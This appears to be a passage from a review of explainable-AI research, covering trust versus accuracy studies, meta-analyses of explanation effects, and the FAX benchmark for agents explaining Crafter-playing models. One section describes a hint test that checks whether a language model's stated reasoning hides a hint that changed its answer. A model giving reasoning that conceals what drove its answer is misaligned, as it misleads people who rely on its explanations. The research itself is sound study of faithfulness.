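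Explanations can increase people's satisfaction without improving their performance. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 70 per cent of people who received explanations written by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its advice and confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the two-feature formula they could see than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed both equally closely.

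Even an accurate measure of trust wouldn't show whether the trust was deserved. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that people who considered AI more explainable tended to report understanding it better, and that those who reported understanding it better tended to trust it more. The paper acknowledges that its data can't show whether people relied on AI appropriately. To find that out, researchers have to record how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

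### What later studies have changed

Meta-analyses support the main finding of these early experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that use similar examples.

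Some recent findings are more favourable. The review of medical imaging found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explanations, though some of these studies may not have separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that when people without medical training judged radiology reports, their majority decision was more likely to be correct if they had received explanations. Explanations can therefore help in particular settings even when their average effect is small.

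People may need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They measured "synergy", which is how much better or worse a person and AI performed together than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after making a decision.

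When people had explanations but no such feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it was +0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. The difference is promising but doesn't prove that feedback caused it, because none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants received feedback after every answer, and explanations still didn't improve on showing the model's confidence.

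Feedback can also be hard to provide outside a laboratory. A loan officer eventually learns whether approved applicants repay, but never whether refused applicants would have repaid. She could therefore discover that the model approves too many applicants, but not that it refuses too many.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that giving reasons both for and against an answer reduces overreliance on AI but makes people more likely to reject good advice. Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also reduce overreliance, which fits the results of the apartment experiments.

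### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which makes plausibility a greater concern. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, written explanations can help non-experts detect disinformation but lead them to trust the AI blindly when it is wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper adds that explanations can help people judge when to rely on a model by making clear how the model's reasoning differs from their own.

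Researchers can test a written explanation by checking whether it predicts the model's answers to changed questions. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan "because the applicant has missed three payments". This implies that the model would still recommend refusal if her address were different, and perhaps that it would recommend approval if she had missed no payments. The researchers make these changes and ask the model again. The explanation's precision is the share of its implied predictions that come true, and its generality is how much of the model's behaviour those predictions cover. A vague explanation may score well on precision because it implies very little.

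Another test checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions that a hint influenced its answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is the share of these switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. The researcher also has to repeat the question without the hint, because some answers change at random.

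The hint test is good at exposing omissions, but a model's explanations could mention every planted hint and still leave out other influences. The changed-question test covers more behaviour, but an explanation can help people predict the model's answers correctly without describing how the model reaches them.

### An agentic benchmark

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions about changed inputs to evaluate AI agents that explain other models. Each agent is a language model that chooses explanation tools, such as SHAP, and turns their outputs into prose. The models the agents explain play Crafter, a survival game. One seeks diamonds, another collects items and a third avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark contains 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why a model made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

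To score an explanation, the researchers give it to Qwen3-32B, the same language model that the agents run on. Qwen3-32B writes five predictions of what the game-playing model would do if particular details of the game changed. The researchers then make those changes and run the game-playing model. Simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

Kim and colleagues' own system, FAX, adds a verification step that splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the uncertain ones on the model. For example, to test the claim that the model makes a pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the game and check whether the model still makes the pickaxe. FAX then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

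| Explanation | Simulation accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency was therefore almost useless as a sign of faithfulness. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft barely helped either, so the improvement came from testing claims rather than from rewriting them. However, the scoring may favour FAX. Each explanation determines its own test questions, and FAX's explanations can report the results of changes it has already tried, which makes them easier to test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation describing a few simple behaviours may receive easier questions, and suggest adding a fixed set of questions for all explanations. They also did not compare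 FAX with a system that ran the model as often but did not check specific claims.

### Can a language model replace human participants?

In this benchmark, a language model reads the explanation and predicts the output in place of a person. The researchers, not the language model, check the predictions by running the game-playing model. This makes the score more trustworthy than a language model's opinion of the explanation, but it doesn't show whether people would make the same predictions.

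One problem is that a language model may be able to predict the outputs without an explanation. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of models trained on familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models, the language model's score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while FAX scored 0.71. The language model's original score therefore probably reflected general knowledge about the data as well as information about the particular model.

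People also have limits that a language model may not share. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples, and people who saw the apartment formula overlooked an obvious oddity. A language model that reads every word might extract information that a busy loan officer would miss, and so give a high score to an explanation that is accurate but too long for her to use.

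Kim and colleagues didn't compare their evaluator with people, and they say a human study is needed to confirm that the gains improve people's understanding. Until such a study exists, simulation by a language model counts as a functionally grounded measure. It is still useful for rejecting explanations whose implied predictions are false. To justify using it in place of people, researchers would have to give people and the language model the same explanations and test questions, and find that the explanations most helpful to the model are also most helpful to people.
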